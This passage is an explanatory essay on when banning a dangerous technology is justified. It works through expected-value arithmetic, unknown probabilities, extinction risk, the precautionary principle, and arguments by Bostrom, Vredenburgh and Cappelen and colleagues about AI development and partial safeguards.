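| 20 million | 2,000 | 2,000, so the ban is better | 800, so production is better |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000, so the ban is better | 4,000, so the ban is better |

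If a disaster would kill 20 million people, the choice depends on how well the ban works. The perfect ban, under which everyone gives up the technology, is justified, but the imperfect ban saves 800 lives a year and loses 1,000. The perfect ban becomes worthwhile once a disaster would kill more than 10 million people, and the imperfect ban once it would kill more than 25 million.

A ban also has to be better than improved controls, not just the existing ones. If a disaster would kill 100 million people, the imperfect ban leaves 6,000 expected deaths a year. If better safeguards could halve the original risk, production would cause 5,000 expected deaths a year and still save 1,000 lives, a net loss of 4,000. Producing the technology with those safeguards would then be better than banning it.

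Narrowing the ban can reverse the result again. Suppose a ban on only the most dangerous version removes the same 40% of the risk but gives up only a tenth of the benefit. At 20 million deaths, it saves 800 lives a year and gives up 100 that the technology would have saved. A ban on mirror bacteria would be narrow, but a ban on general-purpose AI would give up much more, so it would have to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile.

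### Unknown probabilities

For a new technology, the most important number in the calculation may be a guess, which would make the result unreliable. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people have good evidence for the probabilities (as with a coin toss), from uncertainty, where they don't (as with speculation about the afterlife). *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

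Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people and a perfect ban on the technology is possible. An expert who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 should support the ban, because it would prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one who puts it at 1 in a million should oppose it, because it would prevent only 100. Eighty years without a disaster would hardly help settle the argument, since both experts would have given such a record a better than 99% chance.

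Bias makes the guesses worse. Douglas notes that people tend to underestimate harms that affect very large numbers of people and to make judgements that favour themselves. A company that expects to profit from a technology is therefore poorly placed to estimate its dangers. He suggests that a committee of experts could assess them instead, and could give extra weight to the worst outcomes if people are known to underrate them. He treats the resulting figure as an imperfect indicator that other considerations can override.

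Sometimes the best response to uncertainty about a technology's danger is to wait. Suppose a technology would save 1,000 lives a year but could cause a disaster that kills 20 million people, and the yearly chance of that disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100,000. That averages 2,100 expected deaths a year, so producing the technology now would lead to a net loss of 1,100 lives a year. If five years of research could reveal the true chance, and it turned out to be the lower one, production would then save a net 800 lives a year. A five-year ban would therefore be better than either a permanent ban or immediate production. This works only if researchers can learn about the danger without making the technology, and if the ban holds in the meantime.

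### Extinction, and who bears the risk

If a disaster could kill everyone, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh a technology's benefits. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 830,000 expected deaths a year. To justify a technology that saves 1,000 lives a year, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 8 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small. Counting the people who would have been born in later centuries lowers the acceptable chance further.

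Some people reach the opposite conclusion by counting the possible benefits differently. Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive, all of whom will eventually die, and concludes that for them even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

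In a simplified example, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would give them 400. If they care only about the expected length of their lives, they should accept any chance of death below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years is also worth 40 years on average.

The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The arithmetic also treats a 90% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing nine people in ten so that the rest can live for 400 years. A defender can reply that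 everyone faces the same odds in Bostrom's case, but people who don't want superintelligence would have to share the risk with those who do, whereas a patient can refuse risky surgery.

The same problem arises with smaller disasters. Suppose one country has 5% of the world's people and receives all the benefit of the technology, which saves 1,000 lives a year. If a disaster killed 20 million people worldwide, a million of them might be its citizens, or 100 expected deaths a year. Production looks well worthwhile for that country, although the expected deaths worldwide are twice the number of lives saved. A government that counts only its own citizens may therefore reject a ban that would benefit humanity.

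Adding up deaths also ignores how they are spread over time. If a disaster would kill 10 million people, the totals for a perfect ban and controlled production are equal. Some philosophers think people should be risk averse, which would favour the ban, because losing 1,000 lives every year is less terrible than losing 10 million at once. Others would count every life the same, and the calculation can't settle which view is right.

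### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is often proposed for cases where the probabilities are unknown. The philosopher Steve Clarke, in the Rappert and Selgelid volume, distinguishes three versions:

- The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it.
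- The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with a potentially harmful activity.
- A declaration from the 1994 Seas at Risk conference is stricter. If an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient reason to stop it.

The first two versions of the precautionary principle can improve a calculation of expected value. The Rio version stops people from treating an unproven danger as impossible. The Wingspread version requires developers to produce evidence instead of waiting for critics to prove harm. Neither version requires banning a technology just because some risk remains.

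Only the strict version does that, and Clarke shows that it can forbid every option. Nuclear power stations might have a terrible accident, burning more fossil fuel might worsen climate change, and leaving people short of energy might cause social unrest. If each worst case is serious enough to count, the principle rules out all three. It forbids production, but it also forbids the ban that removes 40% of the risk, because the disaster could still happen under that ban.

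Supporters can try to avoid the contradiction by counting only dangers above some threshold. Clarke replies that a high threshold would ignore many of the dangers that concern them, while a low one would bring the contradiction back. When the outcomes are uncertain, nobody knows where to set the threshold.

He thinks people rarely notice the contradiction because they apply the principle to whichever danger comes most easily to mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate, this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 266 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. A ban on a frightening technology could do similar harm if people turned to a more dangerous but familiar substitute.

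Applying the precautionary principle can also lead to different decisions depending on how people group them. Vredenburgh (2025) makes this point about AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*. Suppose the principle requires caution once the chance of disaster reaches 1%, and each new AI system adds 0.01%. No single system comes near the threshold, so a regulator who assessed them one at a time would approve them all. But 200 of them together carry a risk of about 2%, so a regulator who considered the whole series would stop it. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have responded to climate change.

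An expected-value test works better in this case because it has no threshold. If a disaster would kill 100 million people and each new system adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of one, each system adds 10,000 expected deaths. Its benefits have to justify those deaths whether a regulator considers one system or 200.

### Can partial safeguards make things worse?

So far, a better safeguard has always counted in favour of controlled production. Cappelen and colleagues argue that for AI, it may count against it. They assume that AI is sure to fail, that safeguards only postpone the first failure, and that a later failure will be worse. By the same reasoning, they would deny chalk to a climber who is bound to fall, because it would let the climber get higher before falling.

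They don't apply this reasoning to every safeguard. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear weapons. They also accept that a measure could be worth having if it both prevents failures and makes them less severe, like handles fixed to a cliff that a falling climber can grab.

Suppose a failure in year 1 would kill 20,000 people, and that this number doubles with each year the failure is delayed. If safeguards delay the first failure from year 2 to year 6, they raise its death toll from 40,000 to 640,000, which is 16 times as many.

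But this counts only the first failure. If people carry on and AI without safeguards fails every two years, the failures in years 2, 4 and 6 kill 40,000, 160,000 and 640,000 people, or 840,000 in total. In that case, the safeguards would save 200,000 lives by the end of year 6. Leaving them out saves lives only if the early disaster leads people to stop, or at least to become much more careful.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. But that reasoning depends on each climb starting from the ground, and AI developers would still have their knowledge, chips and models after an accident. The next climb would therefore start near where the last one ended. The record of nuclear accidents is also discouraging. The US Air Force kept flying armed bombers round the clock for seven years after the Goldsboro crash.

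The premise that later failures will be worse can also be false. If better hospitals, backups and emergency plans limited the damage from any failure to 50,000 deaths, delaying the first failure would usually be worthwhile. The three philosophers doubt that such measures can keep up, because AI can do damage at random, while preventing or repairing that damage requires precision. They compare perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye. Their argument is a good reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't show that each one must be worse than the last.

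There is also a moral objection to withholding safeguards. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban on AI. The regulator would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect other people. The plan would also need an accident large enough to change minds but small enough to survive, and nobody can reliably arrange that.

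A LessWrong reader responding to Cappelen and colleagues pointed out that the main safety measure many people want is to pause or halt development, which the climber example doesn't fit. If a climber is sure to fall, she is safest coming down while she is still four feet up. So if the philosophers' premises are right, they support stopping production more strongly than leaving out safeguards. But a developer that stops alone doesn't stop its rivals, whose work may still lead to the failure it was trying to avoid.
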